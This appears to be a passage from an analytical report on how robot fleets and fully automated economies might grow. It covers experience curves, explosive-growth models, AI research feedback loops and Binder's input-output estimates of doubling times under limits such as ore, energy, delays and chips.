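These projects also show how much cheaper it is to simulate designs than to build them. Boekel and colleagues trained their controller on up to 8,192 simulated robots at once, in two hours or less on a desktop computer, but tested only four designs physically. *SurGE* tested three. In both projects, simulation correctly predicted which design would do best but underestimated the gain. The predicted gain on the inspection route was 12.6%, against 18.6% in physical tests, and for *SurGE* it was 28%, against 38%. Errors of this size are acceptable when the prediction is too low, but a maker about to order 10,000 robots would need to know that it wasn't too high.

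Some generated designs have had little physical testing. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) printed a four-legged robot and filmed it walking indoors, but with a simplified torso and no head or tail, to make it cheaper to print. It hasn't yet measured whether the gains from simulation carry over to the physical robot.

None of these projects reports that its robot has sold or done paid work. *BRIDGE* comes closest to a product, with a listed price of $1,500, compared with $3,000 to $6,000 for the three humanoids in its comparison. But it releases the design openly for research and acknowledges that so small a robot can't reach far or carry much. AI has made more commercial progress in control software. Unitree, for instance, says it develops reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, for the robots it sells.

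A large gain in a laboratory may also be worth little to an owner. If a warehouse robot draws 500 watts for 4,000 hours a year and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its yearly power bill is $300. Using 35.7% less energy would save about $107. The same improvement would let the robot travel 56% further on each charge, which could be worth much more if charging interrupts its work. For the Digit customer, raising the robot's speed from 80% of a person's to 100% would add $20,800 a year.

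## When the loop fades, compounds or accelerates

If robots get cheaper or faster, the income from each one can pay for more new robots. But each extra robot may earn less than the last, because owners give robots the best-paid jobs first and then compete for what is left. Whether the loop fades, compounds or accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

### Falling costs against falling earnings

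A simple illustrative model compares the two effects. If R is the robot stock as a multiple of today's, earnings per robot fall as R^(−a) and the cost of a robot falls as R^(−b). Doubling the stock cuts earnings per robot by 29% if a = 0.5, and cuts the cost of a robot by 19% if b = 0.3. Unitree's four-legged robots became about 15% cheaper to make with each doubling, which corresponds to b = 0.23.

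The fleet formula g = s·π/c − δ then becomes

g = k·R^(b−a) − δ

where k is the value of s·π/c today. If owners reinvest everything and a robot earns back its cost in a year, k is 1. The formula treats all the world's robots as one fleet that pays for its own growth. As long as k is larger than δ, so that the stock is growing at the start, there are three outcomes:

- If b > a, costs fall faster than earnings, the growth rate keeps rising, and growth runs away.
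- If b = a, the two effects cancel and the stock compounds steadily at k − δ.
- If b < a, growth slows until new robots only replace the ones that wear out. Setting g to zero gives the final stock, R* = (k/δ)^(1/(a−b)).

If robots never wore out, the elasticity E of yearly additions to the stock would be 1 + b − a. Wear changes E, but E stays above 1 when b > a and below 1 when b < a.

Outside money matters most when k is smaller than δ and the stock is shrinking. The fleet that shrank by 5% a year had k = 0.2 and δ = 0.25. If b exceeded a by 1/3, that fleet could support itself once the stock reached (0.25/0.2)³, or about twice its starting size, so investors could stop paying after the first doubling. If b exceeded a by only 0.1, they would have to fund growth to more than nine times the starting size. If b were no larger than a, the stock would shrink again whenever they stopped paying,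 however many robots they had bought. Investors who fund unprofitable robots in the hope of a self-supporting industry are therefore betting that b is larger than a.

### How far a fading loop can go

Even if growth saturates, the final stock of robots can be enormous. With k = 1 and δ = 0.1, a robot pays for itself in a year and lasts ten years on average. If b = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the stock levels off at 10^(1/0.5), or 100 times today's. If a is 0.5 instead, it levels off at 10^(1/0.2), or 100,000 times today's. A starting stock of 50,000 humanoids would grow to 5 million in the first case and 5 billion in the second, more than one for every two people alive today.

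The table shows the stock as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 (steady compounding) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 126 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 45 | 983 | 66 million |
| 50 | 86 | 13,400 | 35 billion billion |
| Final level | 100 | 100,000 | none |

After one year, the three paths are hard to tell apart. After ten years, the growth rate has fallen from 90% a year to 12% with a = 0.8 and to 28% with a = 0.5. But with a = 0.5, the stock would take 97 years to get halfway to its final level, so the boom could outlast several generations. Steady compounding at 90% a year would make the stock absurdly large well before then.

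The robot stock would keep rising past the final level, but more and more slowly. Factories would still make replacements, and costs would keep falling because experience curves depend on everything a factory has ever made. A larger uncertainty is the value of a, which depends on how much robot work customers want and on which tasks people keep. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the final stock a thousand times larger.

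### Infinity in 4.3 years

The runaway case breaks down much sooner. Suppose that earnings never fall (a = 0), cost halves after every three doublings (b = 1/3), k is 0.7 and nothing wears out. The growth equation then has the solution

R = (1 − 0.7t/3)^(−3)

with t in years. The stock is 2.2 times today's after one year, 6.6 times after two, 37 times after three and 3,375 times after four. The first doubling takes almost 11 months, and each one after that takes 79% as long as the one before, so the formula reaches infinity after 4.3 years. Retiring a tenth of the robots each year would delay this by only about four months.

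Some limit that the formula leaves out must slow growth first. Under the formula, a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost $2,000 after 4.2 years, and the stock of robots would be doubling every week. No experience curve is likely to hold that far, because a robot contains metal, motors and batteries that also cost money. If half of today's cost could never fall, growth would still start at 70% a year and accelerate, but it would then settle into steady compounding at close to 140% a year, with the stock doubling about every six months.

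Delivery delays also keep the stock of robots finite at every date, though its growth could still accelerate. If every robot takes six months to arrive, the robots that arrive in any half-year were all ordered in the previous half-year, when owners had a finite sum to spend.

At today's prices, even the runaway formula gives slow growth at first. A customer who runs Agility's Digit for two shifts at human speed has k = 0.31 and δ = 0.2. If every robot owner had the same figures, earnings held up, and cost halved after every three doublings, the first doubling would take nearly five years, compared with more than six if the cost never fell. The formula would reach infinity after about 16 years.

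### When money can buy labour

Published models give similar results for the whole economy if AI systems and robots can do people's jobs, so that reinvested output can add labour as well as machines. Economists call an input "accumulable" when reinvestment can increase it.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments that accumulable labour could make growth explosive. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. This definition is based on speed, so it also covers steady compounding at that rate and one-off jumps of that size.

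Their argument from increasing returns leads to runaway growth. In their model, output is Y = A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K stands for all the physical inputs that money can buy, now including labour. The exponent β is 1 if doubling every input doubles output, as building an exact copy of a factory next to the original should do. Spending also improves technology, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find, output grows at an accelerating rate when

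λ/φ + β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on work by Bloom and co-authors on research productivity. Growth then accelerates if β is above 0.68, which means that doubling the physical inputs raises output by more than 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu find it hard to avoid acceleration in such models, even if doubling the number of factories falls well short of doubling output.

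The condition has nearly the same form as b > a, with improving technology (0.32) in place of b and the shortfall from full copying (1 − β) in place of a. The size of the gap between them matters as much as its sign. Both β = 1 and β = 0.7 satisfy the condition, but with k = 0.7 and no wear, the two-exponent formula reaches infinity in 4.5 years at β = 1 and in 71 years at β = 0.7.

Erdil and Besiroglu support this type of model with historical evidence. The model fits the acceleration of economic growth in the centuries when better technology allowed populations to grow, and the end of that acceleration in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed. It also fits the record of countries at the technological frontier, which have not grown much faster than populations can. Erdil and Besiroglu still give some weight to rival explanations, such as better institutions. The evidence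 is indirect, because the labour force grew through births and not through manufacturing.

Their argument from a fast-growing workforce needs no technical progress at all. Technology stays fixed, returns to scale are constant, and the economy invests a share s of its output in machines and AI workers. Growth then settles at a constant rate, which is above 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

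s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, at 2023 hardware prices, enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would pass the threshold. They warn that a higher estimate of the brain's computing power would raise the cost tenfold and make explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware prices were halving every two and a half years.

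Their $15,000 leaves out the robot's body, which matters a great deal for physical work. Adding the two robot prices used earlier gives these thresholds:

| Worker | Cost | Share of output to invest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 20% |
| Computing and a $30,000 robot | $45,000 | 43% |
| Computing and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |

An economy in which every worker needed a $100,000 body could hardly reach the threshold. The share it must invest would be lower in practice because office work needs no body and one robot may work as many hours as several people. If a $100,000 robot replaced three workers, the share would fall to about 45%, slightly more than the 40% that Erdil and Besiroglu say some East Asian countries have saved. They also calculate that if equipment wore out at around 30% a year, the computing-only economy would have to invest 40% instead of 20%. Their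 calculation treats all equipment as a single type. But the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its whole surplus, depends on what each industry needs from the others.

One argument for explosive growth requires only a one-off jump in output, after which growth can fade. If production needs many different tasks and machines take over nine-tenths of them at almost no cost, people and equipment can concentrate on the remaining tenth, giving each of those tasks ten times the resources. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would then rise 100-fold if tasks were fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). This rise would count as explosive if it took less than about 17 years.

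They consider this the weakest of their arguments because the calculation assumes almost unlimited machine work on the automated tasks. With only about ten times today's input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold even if machines did everything, and the rise could take many decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. These odds apply to an economy in which AI can replace most human labour, so they are little help in predicting whether sales of today's humanoids will keep doubling.

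In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, automating all production raises the growth rate dramatically. Automating research speeds up that increase but may not be enough to produce it alone. The two-exponent formula is consistent with the first result, since the stock still grows at k − δ when a and b are both zero. So for robots, building useful copies with few people may matter more at first than inventing better designs.

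### Loops through research and revenue

Several weak loops can together produce runaway growth even if none could do it alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one industry makes research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

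Two industries whose growth would fade separately can accelerate together if each helps the other expand. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% more robots raises yearly additions of robots by 0.7% and of chips by 0.4%, because robots help to build chip factories. Suppose also that 1% more chips raises yearly additions of chips by 0.7% and of robots by 0.4%. Each industry alone has an elasticity of 0.7, so its growth would fade. But when both stocks rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If the industries have different elasticities, growth accelerates only if the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities exceeds 1.

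In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. As with the 4.3 years above, the date is less informative than the finding that a little automation outside software could make a large difference.

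The result also depends on how well researchers can divide their work. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, though it still predicts that automated research will bring a technological explosion. The two-exponent model makes a similar assumption by keeping b constant. A maker with a million AI engineers would still have to wait for durability tests. If such waits pushed b below a as the stock grew, a loop that began by accelerating would eventually saturate.

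Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to AI companies. Better AI systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which in turn make the systems better. The calculation works for a whole economy's output or for the revenue of one company. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up three loops:

qp/(1 − h) + yt + ypm/(1 − h) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

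| Letter | What rises by 1% | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| p | Efficiency of AI algorithms | AI capabilities |
| q | AI capabilities | Speed at which algorithms improve |
| h | Efficiency of AI algorithms | Speed at which they improve further |
| y | AI capabilities | Revenue or economic output |
| t | Training computing power and data | AI capabilities |
| m | Computing power for research | Speed at which algorithms improve |

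The first term is the research loop, in which better AI systems find better algorithms. In the second term, revenue pays for bigger training runs and more data, and in the third, it pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. If better systems brought in no extra money, y would be zero and only the research loop would remain. The formula assumes that h is below 1 and that a 1% increase in revenue increases the amount of computing power and data added by 1%.

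Cunningham and colleagues have only enough data for a rough estimate of the research loop. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. At 15% a point, research productivity would have had to rise about tenfold between the two models. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point.

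Even that figure is very likely too high, because it relies on the engineers' self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. The recent rise may be steeper than the average since early 2025. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

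On these numbers, the research loop has a strength of just under 0.6, so the two money loops would have to supply a little over 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors fund most of their spending, as they do at most humanoid makers. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the research loop. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

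Robots could depend more on the money loops and less on research, since more robots can earn more money even if their design never improves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a similar ranking for loops in AI. It estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who helped develop the 2026 model of innovation networks, so they add little independent support for that model.

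### When robots build more robots than wear out

All of these conditions concern money or research. Zaccone and colleagues give one for the physical loop, in which working robots help to build new ones. Let x be the number of humanoids in billions, r_A the number of new robots that each working robot contributes per year when the stock is very small, and δ_A the retirement rate. A further number, K_R, describes how that contribution changes as the stock grows. It is positive if a larger stock makes each robot more productive, and negative if robots get in one another's way or run short of materials. The production-feedback number is

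P(x) = (r_A/δ_A)·exp(K_R·x)

and the stock grows through its own production when P(x) > 1. In plain terms, each robot must contribute more than one new robot during its working life. With a ten-year life, that means more than 0.1 a year.

The long-run outcome depends on K_R and on whether robots start out above or below the replacement rate:

| | r_A > δ_A | r_A < δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| K_R negative | Levels off at ln(r_A/δ_A)/\|K_R\| billion | Dies out |
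| K_R zero | Compounds steadily | Dies out |
| K_R positive | Runs away | Dies out below ln(δ_A/r_A)/K_R billion, runs away above it |

For instance, if each robot contributed 0.2 robots a year and lasted ten years, and K_R were −0.5, the stock would level off at about 1.4 billion. If each contributed only 0.09 a year and K_R were 0.1, robots would not quite replace themselves at first, but they would start to once the stock reached about 1.05 billion. Factories run by people would have to build the stock up to that point, just as investors had to fund the unprofitable fleet until it reached its critical size.

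Zaccone and colleagues use the model to estimate when humanoids might equal humans in number. In one set of scenarios, a billion robots start building others in 2050 and, before any feedback, add 4% a year to the stock. Humanoids then match humans in number in about 2100 if K_R is −0.05, in 2090 if it is zero and in 2083 if it is 0.05. Across 4,096 combinations of assumptions, parity by 2100 typically required each robot to contribute about two new ones during its life. The result depended most on how long robots last, when they begin to build one another and the value of K_R, and much less on the number of humanoids in 2025.

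These dates come from scenarios, not observations. Zaccone and colleagues did not estimate r_A or K_R from their robot series either, because it covers robots that people build. They consider the threshold more reliable than the dates. That is right, but mostly because the threshold is just the accounting rule that any stock grows when additions exceed losses.

P is also hard to interpret while robots and people work together. Suppose the world has 50,000 humanoids, builds another 50,000 a year and retires 10,000. If robots do 30% of the work of building them, one could credit robots with 15,000 new machines a year. P would then be 1.5, which counts as self-amplifying. But if people stopped doing the other 70%, production would stop too. Zaccone and colleagues recognise the underlying problem, which is that their r_A combines mining, energy, chips, components and assembly in one number. Full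 autonomy would require robots to keep every supply chain running, not just to reach a high average across them.

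## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

To keep every supply chain running, robots would have to work in the mines, steelworks, power plants and machine shops as well as the robot factories, and all of these would have to grow along with the number of robots. This is why Binder's automated economy takes about a year to double even though each robot pays for itself in six weeks.

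Binder calculates the doubling time from input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

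The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which a set of industries can keep growing if everything left after replacing used materials and worn equipment goes into expansion. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

### A two-industry example

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines. Robots do all the work, and ore and power are free. The economy starts with 100 machines.

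- A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine shop builds two machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The economy grows fastest when its 100 machines are split evenly between the steelworks and the machine shops. The steelworks then make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 new machines that the shops can build. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and 90 are extra, so the von Neumann growth rate is 0.9 a year and the economy doubles in about nine months. With 60 machines in one industry and 40 in the other, it could build only 80 new machines a year. If steel were free, a machine shop could grow by 190% a year, since each machine builds two a year and a tenth of the machines wear out.

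The calculation for hundreds of industries has the same form. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where A·x is the materials that production uses up, D·x is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B·x is the whole stock of equipment and buildings. Growing at rate g requires g·B·x of new equipment each year. Only one value of g lets every industry's output be positive, and that value is the von Neumann growth rate. The matching x is the mix of industries that can sustain it.

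All industries in that mix grow at the same constant rate, because twice as many factories make twice as much and the production methods never change. The von Neumann growth rate therefore describes steady compounding rather than runaway growth.

### Results for the US economy

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to US government data for 398 industries. He combines the 2017 input-output tables, the latest full set, with official figures on equipment, buildings and wear, and Census surveys of how many hours factories run. He also includes public roads, water systems and power companies, which raise the value of the capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

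The calculation rests on two large assumptions. The first is full automation, meaning that robots and AI systems do every job that production needs, including mining, building and repairs. The estimate applies only if this holds. The second is frozen technology, meaning that making a tonne of steel takes the same materials and equipment as in 2017. This probably makes the estimate too low.

Binder first treats labour as free, then includes the cost of the machines that replace it. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 share of a data centre handles the cognitive work for about 130. The table gives annual growth rates.

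| How long factories run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Both at ten times that cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At 0.56 a year the economy doubles in 1.2 years, and at 0.79 in ten to eleven months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could maintain machines faster than people can, but the machines would still need to cool down and have their tools changed.

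Robots matter surprisingly little to these rates. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7% in the present economy, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would matter more. It would cut the growth rate by 41%, from 0.56 to 0.33, and lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, according to a table in a later article by Binder, though he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of the range. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that thousandfold higher computing costs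 could slow growth substantially, though he expects costs to fall quickly enough to end the slowdown.

Coarser tables for 18 rich countries give comparable rates, so the result isn't peculiar to the United States, though the US figure drops from 0.61 to 0.54 when Binder uses the same 45 broad industries as for the others.

Forethought also estimates a first doubling time on the order of a year for robots that build robots with current physical technology. Its main method, which is much cruder than using input-output tables, compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their equipment. If that equipment is worth about two years of output, factories that reinvested everything would need about two years to build as much again, or 1.4 years if each new machine started work at once. This ratio treats a dollar's worth of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar's worth of machine tools.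 It also leaves out the power plants and mines that factories depend on. Input-output tables avoid both problems, so the rough agreement makes the ratio slightly more credible but adds little support for the estimate from the tables.

### Building delays

All the rates so far assume that new equipment starts work as soon as it is made. In practice, it waits an average of about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually.

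With factories running around the clock and no delays, the growth rate is 0.79 a year. It falls to 0.66 if buildings are delayed by six months on average and equipment by about five weeks. With delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it falls to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half. The drop is limited because a given delay reduces the growth rate less when growth is slower.

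### Poorer ore and scarcer oil

An economy that doubles every year soon has to mine poorer ore. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. All this extra equipment would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

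Copper could become a more serious problem later. Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Growing the economy tenfold would lower that to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are bound into ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder's smooth cost curve probably fails near that point. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would be somewhat larger and cables thicker.

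Oil would run short much sooner, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and if it needed ten times as much, growth would fall to 0.41. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

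An economy that switched to electricity could avoid both problems by growing more slowly. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is too high for a grid that depends on today's panels and batteries.

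### When people consume some of the output

People would also want some of the output for themselves. A standard model of saving, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives the best growth rate for a society that cares about consumption both now and later:

growth = (g − ρ)/η

Here g is the von Neumann growth rate after the other adjustments. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they consume more. The consumption figures in the next table use ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. Each row adds one adjustment to those in the row above.

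| Adjustment | Factories run as now | Around the clock, with stops | Every hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robots and computing at expected cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With all four adjustments, the economy doubles every three years if factories keep their present hours and every 2.2 years if they run around the clock. Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put the round-the-clock doubling time between 1.4 and 2.8 years.

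The reduction in the row for mining and fossil fuels looks too small. The row is supposed to cover the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ore, yet it lowers the middle column only to 0.70, far above the 0.45 to 0.50 of the electrified economies. If we instead start from the solar figure and cut it for delays in the same proportion, we get about 0.38. Consumption lowers that to about 0.19, so the economy would take almost four years to double. That is still far faster than today's pace of one doubling every few decades, but much slower than once a year.

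### Changing how things are made

Industries chose their present methods when labour was expensive and a machine could take decades to pay for itself. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if it adapted to cheap robot labour, using only methods that exist now or once did. He puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

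The change he trusts most is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. With construction delays included, this alone brings the rate to 0.88. Three other changes are less certain:

- AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more from the same inputs than average, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.
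- Makers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible fraction of the capital stock.
- Factories could use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage.

All four changes together give a rate of 1.28, or 1.41 if engineers can make equipment as light and short-lived as Binder's more aggressive limits allow.

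Older production methods could also raise the growth rate. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, mostly because firms replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill that employed more people but tied up less capital could therefore suit a robot economy better than a modern one. Binder lets his model choose the cheapest method from five different years for 97 industries whose products have changed little enough to compare. Combined with the first three changes, this raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. He is less confident of these figures because many of the comparisons rely on inflation-adjusted values rather than physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. If he includes only the goods he can compare in physical units and removes the facilities for people, the rate is 1.12.

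Binder did not recalculate the effects of ore and oil depletion for these new methods, an omission that matters most for energy. Without construction delays, an economy that had removed its facilities for people and ran its factories around the clock could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year on the present mix of fuels, but only 0.48 on electricity from today's solar farms. A solar farm would need about 1.6 years to generate enough power to replace itself, counting the power that goes into everything it is made from. A machine-tool factory would need about a month by the same measure. Faster factories would be of limited use without a quicker way to build power plants.

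Better solar technology might remove this limit. Large solar farms now take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them. Much of a panel's mass is there so that it can survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a system that would need to last only one year, and estimates that it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. When he includes the factories that make the parts and the delays between them, he finds that the power system could double in ten days to a month.

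This limit applies only to energy, and it relies on a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Building these cells would use up current reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world power, although seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs may not need caesium. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder finds their limits harder to work out from physics. The estimate is good evidence that energy supply could double in less than a year, but much weaker evidence that an economy could double in a month.

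### Why the start is slower

The von Neumann growth rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, suppose that 90 of the 100 machines are in steelworks and 10 are in machine shops, and that machines can't be moved between the two. The shops can build just 20 machines a year, of which 10 replace worn-out ones, so growth begins at 10% a year instead of 90%. If all new machines go to the shops, the first doubling takes about 16 months. The second takes nine months, because by then the mix is right.

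The US economy has a similar problem on a larger scale. It has plenty of houses, shops and offices, but few factories that make machinery. Binder models the change with 71 broad industries, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months because it starts so low. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows how long energy output would take to grow if new plants started work at once and consumption stayed at today's level.

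| Growth in energy output | Factories run as now | Around the clock, with stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Binder's most plausible cases include construction delays and growing consumption. In these cases, the first doubling takes about four to five years, even with factories running around the clock. For example, if the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvestment, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps, because the machinery industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra money. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still need nearly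 all of them.

The robot stock is less of a constraint, because it would pass 20 million in about four years, roughly in line with Epoch's range for fast production in 2030.

In the version of the model where factories run around the clock with no delays, energy output takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4, then 1.1. The doublings get faster only because the economy is still changing its mix of industries, though they could easily be mistaken for runaway growth. The doubling time then settles at about one year and stays there.

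A simpler calculation shows what the speed of the start depends on. Suppose investors put a share f of today's output into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. Its capital K then follows

dK/dt = g·K + f·Y

where Y is the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of (f·Y/g)·(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. If capital is worth v years of output, the sector matches the old economy once K reaches v·Y, so total output has doubled after

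t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/f).

With g = 0.6 and v = 3, this takes 4.5 years if f is 13%, roughly the share of its output that the United States invests in buildings and equipment. If f is only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Binder gives about five and twelve years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output. Halving g to 0.3 lengthens the two waits to 6.9 and 22.7 years, a larger increase when investment is small.

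Both versions assume that investors put money where it will produce the fastest growth years later. The larger model represents this with an imaginary planner who directs the whole economy, but real investors would make mistakes or wait to see what others did. Binder expects them to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. This would raise the prices of physical goods at first, and factories might hire more people while the boom lasted.

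### Chip factories

Chipmaking is the industry most likely to make the model's averages misleading. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's equipment every year, because their supply chain is complex and has long waits. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back the doubling, and that the industry could make up for long waits by starting more production at once. The reader wasn't convinced that more money could solve the problem, and suggested that chips might become the obstacle after a few doublings instead of at the start. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed an obstacle hidden inside a larger industry.

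Chips could limit the growth of the whole automated economy even though they are a small share of total capital. In a model with fixed production methods, every industry must eventually grow at the same rate as the slowest one that the others need. If chip output could double only every two years, the whole economy would eventually slow to that pace, even if chips made up less than 1% of output. It could avoid this by using fewer chips per robot. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to make in large numbers because they don't need the most advanced printing machines. That would help if robots could run on them, but computing would cost more if the same work took many more chips.

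### Who would want the output

Input-output tables show what industry can make, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Hardly anyone would in the fastest-growing mix, where factories would mostly buy from one another to build more factories.

A commenter defended this by comparing it to automated factories on an alien planet, which could keep expanding whether or not the local creatures wanted their products. That is physically possible, but as long as people own the factories, they need a reason to keep building them. The commenter's examples were arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology. The first reader thought these were special scenarios, not a normal continuation of economic growth. Binder considers an arms race quite likely, because countries and companies would reinvest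 to avoid falling behind their competitors.

His evidence is mostly arithmetic. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour would find that gap hard to ignore. But the arithmetic doesn't show that it would respond by building more factories, since it could also negotiate limits or try to keep machines and chips from its rival.

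Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the broader criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. He argues only that if it does happen, neither a shortage of ore nor the wait for buildings would prevent fast growth. The tables don't fully support even this narrower claim. Leontief's steel forecast looked five years ahead in an economy where most industries stayed in proportion, while Binder's machinery industry grows to 16 times its present share. Erdil and Besiroglu are cautious about confident predictions of explosive growth for a similar reason, because the models have never been tested under such conditions.

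### Regulation and rivalry

Governments could slow this down with permits, safety rules or bans. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and the temptation to break the agreement would never go away.

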